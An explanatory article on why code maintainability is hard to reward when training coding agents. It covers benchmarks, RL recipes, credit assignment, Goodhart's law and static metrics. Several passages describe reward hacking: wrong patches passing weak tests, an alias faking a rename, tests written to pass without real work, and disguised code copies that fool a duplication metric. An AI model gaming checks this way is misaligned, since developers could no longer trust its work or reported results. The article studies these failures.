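# Code maintainability and other slow-to-appear qualities: why they are hard to reward in training, and how they can be measured

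## What maintainability is, and how coding agents are trained and tested

Maintainability is how easily and safely people or AI systems can understand, change and extend a piece of code after delivery. It matters because most useful software keeps changing. Users want new features, the libraries it depends on release new versions, and prices and laws change. Code that works perfectly today may be hard to change next year, and often nobody finds out until then. A quality that shows only long after delivery is a long-horizon property, and maintainability is the best-studied example.

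Maintainability has become a pressing concern because of coding agents, which are AI models that read a codebase, edit files and run commands in a loop to carry out a request. Developers train and test these agents mostly on whether a single change works, which is weak evidence of how easy the next ten changes will be.

### Maintainability and technical debt

The usual definition comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023). The standard treats maintainability as one characteristic of a product, alongside others such as security and safety. *Maintainability*, a reference page on this family of standards, defines it as how effectively and efficiently someone can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new circumstances. The page lists five components: modularity, reusability, analysability,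 modifiability and testability. Analysability is how well a developer can work out what an intended change will affect, what is causing a failure, and which parts need editing. Modifiability is how far the product can be changed "without introducing defects or degrading existing product quality".

Analysability and modifiability both refer to a change that has not happened yet. A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a shop delivers to Germany for 5 euros and to France for 8. Express delivery adds 10 euros, and a return costs half the standard price. Here is one way to write the function:

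```python
def shipping_price(country, kind):
    if kind == "standard":
        return 8 if country == "FR" else 5
    if kind == "express":
        return (8 if country == "FR" else 5) + 10
    if kind == "return":
        return (8 if country == "FR" else 5) / 2
```

And here is another:

```python
RATES = {"DE": 5, "FR": 8}

def shipping_price(country, kind):
    rate = RATES[country]
    if kind == "standard":
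        return rate
    if kind == "express":
        return rate + 10
    if kind == "return":
        return rate / 2
```

Six tests cover the function, one for each combination of two countries and three kinds of delivery. Both versions pass all six.

Now the shop starts delivering to Norway, for 12 euros. A developer adds one entry in the version with the table, but has to find and edit three lines in the version with the copied rules. If they miss the line for returns, the function applies the German rate and charges 2.50 euros for a Norwegian return instead of 6. The six tests still pass, since none of them involves Norway. Unless someone writes a test for Norwegian returns, a customer or an accountant will probably be the first to notice the error.

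Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that a change made today adds to later changes. The comparison goes back to Ward Cunningham's 1992 report *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*. Cutter's profile *Ward Cunningham* reprints the key passage. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, but leaving it unpaid is dangerous: "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt." In the shipping function, the interest is two additional edits per new country, plus the risk of forgetting one. David Parnas's 1994 paper *Software Aging* describes the wider pattern. Programs age when nobody adapts them to new needs, and also when people who don't understand the original design keep changing them.

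### What upkeep costs

How much can this matter to a team? Shore (2026), in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, offers a simple model. He assumes that every month a team spends writing code commits it to 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in each year after that, for as long as the code exists. Maintenance here means bug fixes, cleanup and upgrades of dependencies, with no new features. Over ten years, then, one month of coding costs

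10 + (9 × 5) = 55 days of upkeep,

or more than two and a half months of work at 21 working days a month. The obligations pile up as the code does. In Shore's model a team has less than half its time left for new work after 31 months. If upkeep costs half as much, the team reaches that point after 68 months, and if it costs twice as much, after 10.

Shore then gives the team a coding agent in month 36. If the agent doubles output and each unit of that output takes twice as much work to maintain, each month's output adds four times as much maintenance as before, and productivity falls back to its earlier level after about five months. If the agent's code is as easy to maintain as the team's own, each month still adds twice as much maintenance because there is twice as much new code, and the gain lasts 19 months. The gain is permanent only if maintenance per unit halves. If the team gives up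 the agent, it loses the extra speed at once but still has to maintain the code.

Shore's inputs are illustrative. He presents them as what a crowd of 50 developers might answer, and argues that the exact values do not affect his point. He also concedes that the late-stage startups he advised were not quite as badly off as his curve, perhaps because they left bugs unfixed, hired more people or started over. The model is good evidence that long-run productivity is very sensitive to how much time maintenance takes, but it doesn't show whether agents increase or reduce that time. Shore adds that an agent might speed up maintenance work even if the code gets no easier to maintain. Whether that would be enough depends on how much harder the code becomes to maintain, which has to be measured.

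### The standard test of a coding agent

The usual measurement looks at something else. Nearly all the well-known tests of coding agents follow the design of SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023 that takes its tasks from the history of real open-source projects. A project keeps its code in a repository, together with a recorded history of changes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describe essentially the same procedure:

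1. The benchmark's builders pick a change that human developers once made to fix a bug or add a feature, and restore the repository to its state just before that change.
2. The agent receives this snapshot and the text of the issue, which is the original bug report or feature request. It does not see the tests that will decide the result.
3. The agent explores the code, edits it, and hands in a patch, a set of edits that forms one unit.
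4. A grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must start to pass, which shows that the patch does what the issue requested. Pass-to-pass tests already passed before and must keep passing. They are there to catch regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and no longer work after it.
5. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The share of tasks an agent resolves is its resolve rate.

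The test ends there, and no one edits the patched code again. If the issue had been "add shipping prices for Germany and France" and the hidden tests were the six above, both versions of the function would count as resolved and get the same score.

In some cases the procedure works against good structure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the benchmark, explains that its prompt tells models not to change the tests because a model might otherwise reorganise the code sensibly and fail, for example because it renamed a method that the original tests call. OpenAI found a similar problem in a task from the Python tool pylint. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that organises the code differently fails.

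SWE-bench Verified is the most quoted version of the benchmark. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. According to the difficulty labels in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), 455 of the 500 tasks take less than an hour. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because scores are near the maximum. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0% on September 1, 2026.

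OpenAI had already stopped reporting its own scores on February 23, 2026, for two reasons. First, it had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. Some tests required one particular implementation, and others checked for behaviour that the description left out. Second, every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, so the answers had evidently been in the training data. About 82 tasks were faulty, and a model that scores 97.0% fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. One likely reason is that the model memorized the answers, although a strong model may also have become good at guessing what the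 tests require.

OpenAI's recommended replacement was SWE-Bench Pro, whose reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that around 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaked answers and a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume. That would make the scores more trustworthy as measures of single patches, but even a benchmark with flawless tests and no leaks would not measure what happens after the code is delivered. Training an agent on the same kind of test would have the same limit.

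### From test result to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. When the task is to resolve a software issue, the test suite is the obvious source of the reward. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and recommend using test results as the main reward wherever a repository has tests, and other signals only as support. Passing tests is the most reliable available sign that a patch works. They also point out that software has several competing goals, including readability, which a single reward captures poorly.

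A current example is Arctic-SWE, a training recipe that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, published in October. Most of the authors' experiments use Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In the main training run each update draws on 16 tasks, and the model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, at each of them. In every rollout it works in its own isolated copy of the repository, with one tool for running commands and one for editing files, for at most 100 turns. If the final code passes the task's tests, the reward is 1. If it fails them, the reward is 0. (Rollouts that break the rules on format or length get −1.)

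The algorithm then compares the eight rollouts with each other. Each one receives an "advantage":

advantage = its own reward − the average reward of the eight

Suppose two of the eight rollouts pass the tests and six fail. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. The update makes everything the model wrote in the passing rollouts more likely, including its reasoning and commands, and everything in the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The recipe also permanently removes such a task from training, on the grounds that the model has mastered it.

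For the shipping function, if one of the only two passing rollouts copies the country rules three times and the other uses a table, both get +0.75, and training reinforces the copying as strongly as the table. If all eight rollouts pass, four in each style, the algorithm discards the group. The reward neither favors nor penalizes clean code, though the model may still write it out of habits from earlier training.

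The method works well for producing patches that pass tests. Training raised the small model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 65.0%, and that of a larger model in the same family from 56.2% to 65.7%. But Liu and colleagues also checked how far the tests in their training data could be trusted, even on the narrow question of whether a patch is correct. Of the 21,099 tasks they collected from three public datasets, 17,861 passed the standard validation, which confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix. They then had an AI agent write plausible but wrong patches for the tasks and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 of the validated tasks, about 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward.

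Snowflake, the company behind the project, gives the example of an issue in a hardware-design library, a request to follow Python in renaming `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The tests only check that the name `EnumType` exists, so all 20 pass if one line makes `EnumType` a second name for `EnumMeta`, even though nothing has been renamed. Training can push a model towards shortcuts like this. They are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

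Better tests help. The researchers strengthened the tests of 4,889 such tasks and trained the model on them twice, once with the old tests and once with the new. With the stronger tests, the model scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the run with the old tests never got above 55.5% in its first 350 steps. The model also "mastered" fewer of its training tasks with the stronger tests, 29.0% against 40.9% by step 250, presumably because the old tests had accepted some wrong solutions. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run per setting, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every checkpoint.

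Stronger tests of this kind catch incorrect patches. But both shipping functions return the correct price for every country the shop serves, so no test of their present behaviour could distinguish between them. The difference appears only when someone has to add another country, such as Norway.

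## Why a reward for maintainability is hard to build

To distinguish the two shipping functions, a reward would have to reflect how much work later changes take. Such a reward is easy to define but hard to compute, because nearly everything in the definition is unknown when the agent submits its patch.

### Maintainability as an expected cost

For a piece of code c, the definition is

V(c) = −E[ sum over k of γ^k · C(r_k, c_(k−1), m) ]

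where k counts the later requests: 1, 2, 3 and so on. The code as delivered is c, or c_0. The first request, r_1, might be "deliver to Norway for 12 euros". A maintainer m, who may be a person or an AI model, turns c_0 into c_1 to fulfil it, then turns c_1 into c_2 for the second request. C is what each step costs in working time, tokens or money, including the cost of any mistakes. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives distant costs less weight than near ones. E stands for the average over all the futures that might follow, weighted by how likely they are, and the minus sign gives code that is cheap to maintain a higher value.

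Suppose that effort is measured in edited lines, γ is 0.9, and each of the next three requests adds a country. The version with the table needs one edit per request, so its discounted total is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 and its value is about −2.4. The version with the copied rules needs three edits per request, so its value is about −7.3. This assumes that the maintainer keeps adding to the copies. If they switch to a table while adding Norway, the first request takes more edits and the next two take one each. The formula accounts for such changes by including c_(k−1), the code as the previous change left it.

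The idea is old in software engineering. Lassing, Bengtsson and colleagues, in *Modifiability through Architecture Analysis*, multiplied the effort each possible change would take by its probability and averaged the results. The formula above also includes the order of the changes and who makes them.

### Late results and unknown requests

The tests in a training run give their result as soon as a rollout ends, but the costs in V build up over months. Delay alone makes it harder to work out which earlier actions caused a result, a problem called temporal credit assignment. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two standard ways of learning. Temporal-difference methods correct the estimate for each step using the estimate for the next, so information about a late result moves backwards slowly, and the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the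 delay. Monte Carlo methods wait for the final result and average over complete histories. Their estimates are noisy because everything that happens in the meantime also affects the result.

The problem is already serious within a single coding task. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) cites a setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Comparing whole rollouts, as Arctic-SWE does, gives all those tokens the same credit. Zhang roughly estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action in a 100-turn task is about 100 times lower than for a single response. A real maintenance history adds months of work by other people and agents. If a result takes six months to arrive, the developer has probably replaced the model by then.

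The future requests are also unknown, and which version is better can depend on them. Suppose the carrier changes the base rates for express delivery only, to 6 euros for Germany and 10 for France. The version with copied rules needs one edited line. The version with the table needs two edits: a second table and a new line to read it. If the next request is a new country with probability p and this express change otherwise, the expected number of edits is 1 + 2p for the copied rules and 2 − p for the table. The table needs fewer edits on average only if p is above one third.

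*How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, by Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet, examines how well people can forecast such requests. In 1999 the researchers asked people involved in a large Dutch customs system which changes they expected, and collected 13 scenarios. By February 2001 there were 117 change requests. Of these, 61 concerned implementation bugs, which the forecast had deliberately left out. The scenarios had anticipated only 5 of the other 56, and only 2 of the 11 that the researchers classed as complex. Nine of the 13 scenarios had not happened.

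One unexpected request was to let several employees work on the same customs declaration. The whole system was designed around the rule that one person handles each declaration, so the change affected almost every component. The researchers also foresaw a change to the business process but misjudged how much work it would take. They expected it to affect only one component, but it required changing the structure of the system.

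This study covered one system over about 18 months, and Lassing and colleagues admit that they interviewed too few users, so better interviews might have caught more of the requests. But some requests came from changes in national and EU rules that nobody at the customs office could have listed in advance.

A reward may not need such a complete forecast, though. Lassing and colleagues point out that a comparison of two designs only has to consider the changes that affect them differently. In the shipping example, it is enough to know whether p is above one third. But if the assumed mix of requests is wrong, training will consistently favor the wrong designs, however many rollouts it uses.

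### Who does the maintenance

C also depends on the maintainer, m. A tired developer may miss the line for returns, but a good coding agent may find all three copies in seconds, which leaves little difference between the two versions. The maintainer could be a person, the model that wrote the code, or a stronger model released next year, and the same patch would have a different value for each.

Evidence from agents is mixed on whether code that is hard for people to maintain is also hard for models. CodeHealth is a quality score calibrated on how maintainable code is for humans. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) studied 465 changes written by agents and found that the score is also associated with how many tokens AI reviewers use. So at least some of what makes code hard for people seems to make models use more tokens.

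But models respond differently to the same problem in a repository. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined what happens when a repository's instruction file for agents contains outdated lines. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time and an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs. They usually recovered, so the extra work did not show up in their success rates. That work took different forms in different models, and the paper concludes that measuring the effect on one model reveals little about the effect on another.

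The cheapest maintainer to use in training is the model itself, but the model could then learn to write code that suits its own habits and that other maintainers find hard to work with. Using several different maintainers would reduce this risk but cost several times as much.

### Shared blame and the history that never happened

Many patches have usually contributed to a problem by the time it appears. Suppose one patch copies the country rule into the line for returns, and another deletes a test that checked every kind of delivery for each country in use. A customer then receives the wrong refund for a Norwegian return. Undoing either patch would have prevented the error, so a simple method that judges each patch by what would have happened without it assigns the full harm to both, and the total is twice the actual harm.

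The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the extra work more fairly. It averages the work a patch adds over every order in which the patches could have been added to the project. Here each patch gets half. Zhang describes methods that apply this to the steps of a model's reasoning, and notes that an exact calculation for n steps requires 2^n combinations. For ten patches that is 1,024 versions of the project, many of which would not run because later patches build on earlier ones.

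A reward that adds up all later failures also mixes two problems that need different fixes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates code debt, where the structure of the code makes a change harder, from inherited test failures, where the code already fails a test of earlier behaviour before the new task begins. Better structure helps with code debt, while preventing inherited failures calls for catching broken behaviour before it carries over into the next task.

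Even if only one patch were to blame, measuring its effect would require comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different patch, and only the first can be observed. If the team chose the copied rules, nobody sees how the same year would have gone with the table. Records from many projects don't necessarily solve this problem, as Zhang shows with a small mathematical example. Translated roughly to software, developers use tables in projects of type X and copied rules in projects of type Y, the records don't include the project type, and maintenance succeeds everywhere. Tables could be better on average, because copied rules would have failed in type X and tables would have worked in type Y. The records fit equally well with copied rules being better on average, because copied rules would have worked in type X and tables would have failed in type Y. No analysis of the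 records alone can determine which is true.

The remedy is to restore the same starting state, try both options and keep everything else equal. This is often possible with software because a repository is easy to copy. Somebody still has to choose the requests and the maintainer, and pay for the work twice.

### How small the signal is

Suppose all of this is solved, and each patch eventually gets a single honest result: a later change succeeds or fails. The agent writes one of two patches with equal probability. After the first, the later change succeeds 50% of the time, and after the second, 55%. The average is 52.5%, so the choice of patch moves the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points in either direction:

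variance due to the choice of patch = 0.025² = 0.000625

variance of one pass-or-fail result ≈ 0.25

share explained by the patch = 0.000625 ÷ 0.25 = 0.25%

The other 99.75% comes from everything else, such as how the maintainer approached the task. If training compares one result from each patch, the better patch wins 27.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.50), the worse one wins 22.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.45), and the rest are ties. So when the results differ, training reinforces the worse patch 45% of the time. The difference between the patches still matters, because over 10,000 later changes the better one leads to 500 fewer failures.

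### Why a stand-in fails under optimisation

The obvious workaround is to reward a proxy, meaning something measurable today that usually goes along with maintainability, such as short functions or little duplicated code. Proxies are already common in training. For example, Masud and colleagues describe SWE-RL, a method that runs no tests and instead rewards patches for their similarity to a reference patch.

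The trouble with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If maintainability and the error vary equally and both follow a bell curve around zero, a patch that scores 4 has an expected true maintainability of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless because higher scores still mean better code on average.

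In the extremal form, which is worse, a relationship that holds for the code people normally write fails outside that range. Shorter functions may well be easier to understand in ordinary code, but a model under strong pressure to shorten them could split a program into hundreds of one-line functions. A maintainer would then have to trace a long chain of calls to follow a single calculation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cautions that such breakdowns are hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning.

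Causal failures occur when raising the proxy does not advance the goal. Careful programmers tend to write both many tests and good code, so having many tests is correlated with good code. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a language model that, when told to add tests, writes passing tests without the development effort that normally makes tests a sign of correct code.

In the adversarial form, an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this form out because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, but expected that later models might not be. Reinforcement learning can produce much the same result without any intention, simply by repeating whatever scored well. Suppose the reward penalises repeated expressions. The shipping function could then contain the country rule in three forms:

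```python
8 if country == "FR" else 5
5 if country != "FR" else 8
{"FR": 8}.get(country, 5)
```

All three expressions give the same prices. A tool that looks for identical text finds no duplication, but a change for Norway still takes three edits, and a developer who searches for the first expression will miss the other two. The code scores better on duplication even though it has become harder to maintain.

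Optimising a proxy can do more damage the further the proxy can diverge from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect depends mainly on the rare, very large discrepancies. When these are common enough (a long-tailed distribution), optimising the proxy further can harm the goal rather than just stop helping it. The disguised copies suggest that large discrepancies are easy to create in code, though a single example can't show how common they are.

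Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally defined reward hacking, the exploitation of such gaps. They call a proxy hackable if one policy, or way for the agent to behave, can score higher on the proxy than another but do worse by the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can't score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

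That harmless case depends on the robot having only a few fixed options. If a policy may also choose among them at random, with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. To see why, suppose one model passes 90% of its tasks with clean code and another passes 90.1% with copied rules. A reward for passing tests favors the second model, but anyone who would give up more than 0.1 percentage points of pass rate for clean code prefers the first. Pass rates can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so some pair of models is always close enough for the two rankings to disagree.

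In the theorem, "hackable" means that some change in the model's behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, but training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and say that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice with some care. But they also cite earlier experiments in which deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a model that does worse on the true reward than the one training started from. For maintainability, this means comparing the code a model writes before and after training, as in Qwen's study of rewards for coding agents.

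### Can ordinary training cope?

Training can pick up a small, consistent advantage despite the noise in individual results, because the advantage adds up over many rollouts while the random errors cancel out. A run of 350 updates with 16 tasks and eight rollouts each, roughly the scale of the Arctic-SWE experiments, produces 44,800 rollouts. If half of them used each style and every one had a maintenance result, the measured difference between the styles would have a standard error of about half a percentage point. The true difference of five points would then be easy to detect. A small evaluation could miss it, since reliable detection takes roughly 1,600 results per style.

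So noise alone does not make the reward impossible, but obtaining 44,800 maintenance results takes a lot of work. If each result requires ten follow-up tasks, the run needs 448,000 additional tasks. Averaging also removes only random error, not errors caused by the wrong mix of requests, an unrepresentative maintainer, or a proxy that the model has learned to exploit.

Another approach is to predict the late result and immediately reward the agent based on that prediction. Many reinforcement learning systems train a value function, a model that estimates future reward from the present state. RUDDER trains a model on completed episodes to predict the total reward, and then gives each step a reward equal to the change in that prediction. Suppose the shipping function grew over three patches, and a good model again predicts three new countries. After the first patch, which states the country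 rule once, the predicted total penalty is 2.4. The second patch copies the rule for express delivery, which raises the prediction to 4.9, and the third copies it for returns, which raises it to 7.3. The second and third patches each receive a penalty of about 2.4 before any new country is added.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that redistributing the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged, and on artificial tasks with delayed rewards RUDDER learned far faster than the standard methods. But it learns from completed episodes, so somebody must first collect many projects whose later costs are known, and the predictor may be inaccurate on code written by a newer model. Once the model is trained on the predictor's estimate instead of the real outcome, the estimate becomes a proxy subject to Goodhart's law. Zhang makes a similar point about learned critics in general, which remain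 proxies until someone checks their estimates against what happens when an agent actually continues from the state being judged.

More recent methods mostly refine how to divide an existing reward. *SWE-MILE* (2026) gives coding agents credit for milestones on the way to a patch. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for single steps, and had the highest average success rates of the methods it compared. It used small models on simulated household and shopping tasks, where the result is known at the end of the episode. These methods could become useful for maintainability once there are maintainability outcomes to base a reward on.

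A more direct solution is to make episodes longer. If an agent must handle ten requests in a row on the same code, its early shortcuts reduce its later rewards. The reward needs no proxy for code structure, and different rollouts from the same starting point partly show how later work would have gone if the early code had been written differently. This is probably the most promising solution. In support of it, *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which tests agents on continuous development, found that rework and error recovery increased as technical debt accumulated.

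In the same study, agents at one stage needed only about 0.83 times as much effort as agents that did the tasks separately, because they remembered what they had learned about the code. An agent that remembers its own confusing design may find it easy to change, while a newcomer would struggle. Clearing the memory between requests would help. Some agents also gave up early, so low effort does not always mean that a change was easy. Longer episodes also make credit assignment harder, since ten tasks of 64 turns each add up to 640 turns. The designers of the training still have to choose the requests.

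### Will cheap rewriting make maintainability unimportant?

The last objection is that code may not need to be easy to change if an AI model can rewrite the program in minutes. In the formula, the option to rewrite limits C, because a maintainer who can replace the code with effort W never has to spend more effort than that on a change. For the shipping function, W is close to zero, so the choice between the table and the copied rules hardly matters.

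The blog Code Simplicity accepts this argument for what it calls disposable software, such as a planner for a single children's party. According to the blog, code quality does not matter when failures do little harm, few people or systems depend on the program, and both rewriting and maintaining it take little effort. The blog predicts that most future software will be disposable, but that the most important systems will remain durable, with many users and serious consequences when something breaks.

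For those systems W includes much more than typing the code. A replacement must preserve behaviour that other programs rely on, including undocumented behaviour, and it must work with years of existing data. Better models will make this work easier, so the range of software that is easy to replace should grow. But a rewrite still needs a reliable description of what the program has to do. If the tests and documents provide that description, they have to be easy to understand and change.

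Large systems also tend to get harder to work on with every change. Code Simplicity argues that confusing code forces people and models into changes that make it more confusing, until they can no longer modify it reliably. The programmer Kent Beck describes the same process in a talk for IT Revolution. He says each feature an AI adds reduces the options for later changes, and without cleanup the software can eventually become impossible to change. A good enough rewriting agent could rescue such a project. Whether that would take less work than steady upkeep has to be tested, and the answer will change as models improve.

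### Other qualities that appear late

Most of these obstacles apply to any long-horizon property: the result comes late, it has many causes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and quick measures become less reliable once they are optimized (Goodhart's law). Teaching is an example, since lessons are partly meant to help students learn later material. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take the same later courses. Random assignment makes the comparison between professors fair, and the required courses play the role of future requests that are known in advance. Differences between introductory calculus professors explained about 0.25% of the variance in students' later grades, as little as the patch in the calculation above.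 Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to rank low on their students' later results, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The underlying covariance was not statistically significant, so the study is only weak evidence that good exam results come with worse later learning, but it doesn't support using exam results as a proxy for later learning. Dependence on a particular maintainer is more specific to code, although a lesson's value similarly depends on who teaches the next course. Code is easier to study than teaching in one respect, because researchers can copy a repository and give both copies the same next task.

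## Measures computed from the code itself

The training run in the last calculation would need 448,000 follow-up tasks to measure how much work its patches cause later. A static measure is a number computed from the text of the code without running it, which takes seconds. The same code always gets the same score, so the measure adds no random noise to a reward. It also doesn't require anyone to predict future requests or choose a maintainer. Researchers have proposed hundreds of such measures since the 1970s, and the question is whether code that scores well is easier to change.

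### How the main measures work

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a piece of code, which for an ordinary function is the number of decisions plus one. The shipping function with copied rules has three `if` statements and three inline choices between France and Germany, so it scores 7. The version with the table has only the three `if` statements and scores 4. The count helps with planning tests, but it ignores how the decisions are arranged. *The cross cyclomatic complexity* (2020) shows two Java methods that both score 4, although one is plainly harder to follow. A long list of simple cases can score very high and still be easy to read.

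Cognitive complexity, designed at the software company SonarSource, is meant to correct this by giving nested decisions more points. Each decision adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. The version with the copied rules scores 9, because each `if` adds 1 and the choice of country inside it adds 2. The version with the table scores 3.

Duplication tools look for code that occurs more than once and usually report the share of duplicated lines. Most ignore very short matches, so they would probably miss the repeated country rule.

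The Maintainability Index combines several measures. According to Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister derived it in 1992 from a small set of Hewlett-Packard systems. Engineers rated how maintainable each system was, and the researchers looked for the formula that best reproduced the ratings. Microsoft's *Code metrics* gives the version used in its programming tools:

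MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 × ln V − 0.23 × G − 16.2 × ln L) × 100 / 171)

Here L is the number of lines and G the cyclomatic complexity. V is the Halstead volume, the number of symbols in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. Tools count symbols in slightly different ways. By a simple hand count (names, values, keywords, operators and pairs of brackets), the results are:

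| | Copied rules | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Lines (L) | 7 | 9 |
| Cyclomatic complexity (G) | 7 | 4 |
| Symbols, of which different | 47, 19 | 39, 24 |
| Halstead volume (V) | 200 | 179 |
| Maintainability Index | 64.5 | 62.9 |

The version with the copied rules gets a slightly higher index because it is two lines shorter. If a tool scores only the function and skips the line that defines the table, the version with the table scores higher, by 64.8 to 64.5. Microsoft marks anything from 20 upwards green, so both versions pass easily. The formula weights length heavily, so doubling the number of lines lowers the index as much as adding 49 decisions.

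Two commercial tools instead check code for specific problems. SonarSource's SonarQube applies hundreds of rules and assigns each violation an estimated repair time. Its maintainability rating, from A to E, is based on the total repair time divided by the estimated time to write the file, at roughly half an hour per line. CodeHealth, from the company CodeScene, looks for "code smells", patterns that often indicate a design problem, such as deeply nested logic or a method that does too much. It scores each file from 1 to 10 based on their number and severity. CodeScene calls files scoring 9 or higher healthy and puts those below 4 in its worst category.

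### Do the scores match what people find hard?

*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) compares these scores with professional developers' judgements of 304 Java files from five open-source projects. At least three people rated each file. The table gives the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

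| Measure | Probability of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| CodeHealth | 0.95 |
| Number of lines | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| Average single expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's ratio of repair time to writing time | 0.60 |

Counting lines did as well as CodeHealth. SonarQube's ratio did badly because it divides by length, which gives very small files poor ratings. One five-line class with three minor violations received a D, although the experts considered it maintainable. Tornhill founded CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth, and Borg leads its research, so they had a commercial interest in a good result for CodeHealth and a poor one for SonarQube. They did publish the tie with line counting, which went against that interest.

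Expert ratings are still opinions, but there is also some evidence from measured behaviour. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets and found that people took longer to understand snippets with higher cognitive complexity. *Code Red* (2022), another CodeScene study, covered 39 commercial codebases. Files in the worst CodeHealth category had 15 times as many defects as healthy files, and developers needed 124% more time for a task in them. But files with low CodeHealth scores also tend to be long, and long files take more work whatever their structure.

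In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues tested whether code smells make maintenance take longer. Four companies had each independently built their own version of the same web-based information system. The researchers hired six professional developers to carry out three maintenance tasks on one version and then repeat them on another, which took each developer three to four weeks. A plug-in recorded how long they spent on every file. After adjustment for file size and the number of changes to each file, none of the 12 code smells was significantly associated with extra effort, and one was associated with less.

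That adjustment may be too strict. If a smell forces a developer to revise a file more often, correcting for the number of revisions removes part of the harm. With only six developers, the study could also have missed modest effects. Even so, it is strong evidence against assuming that every smell adds maintenance effort. Earlier research on duplication, which Sjøberg and colleagues review, was similarly mixed. In two Java projects, only 36% of the duplicated code had to be changed consistently. The copied shipping rules are harmful because a new country affects all three copies, but counting copies does not separate harmful duplication from harmless duplication.

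Much of the disagreement about these measures comes from how studies account for code size. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found about one decision for every four executable lines in one mature software library, so cyclomatic complexity, which counts decisions, added almost no information beyond a line count. In *Revisiting the debate*, Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022) examined about 730,000 Java methods from 47 projects and showed that earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions partly because they treated size differently.

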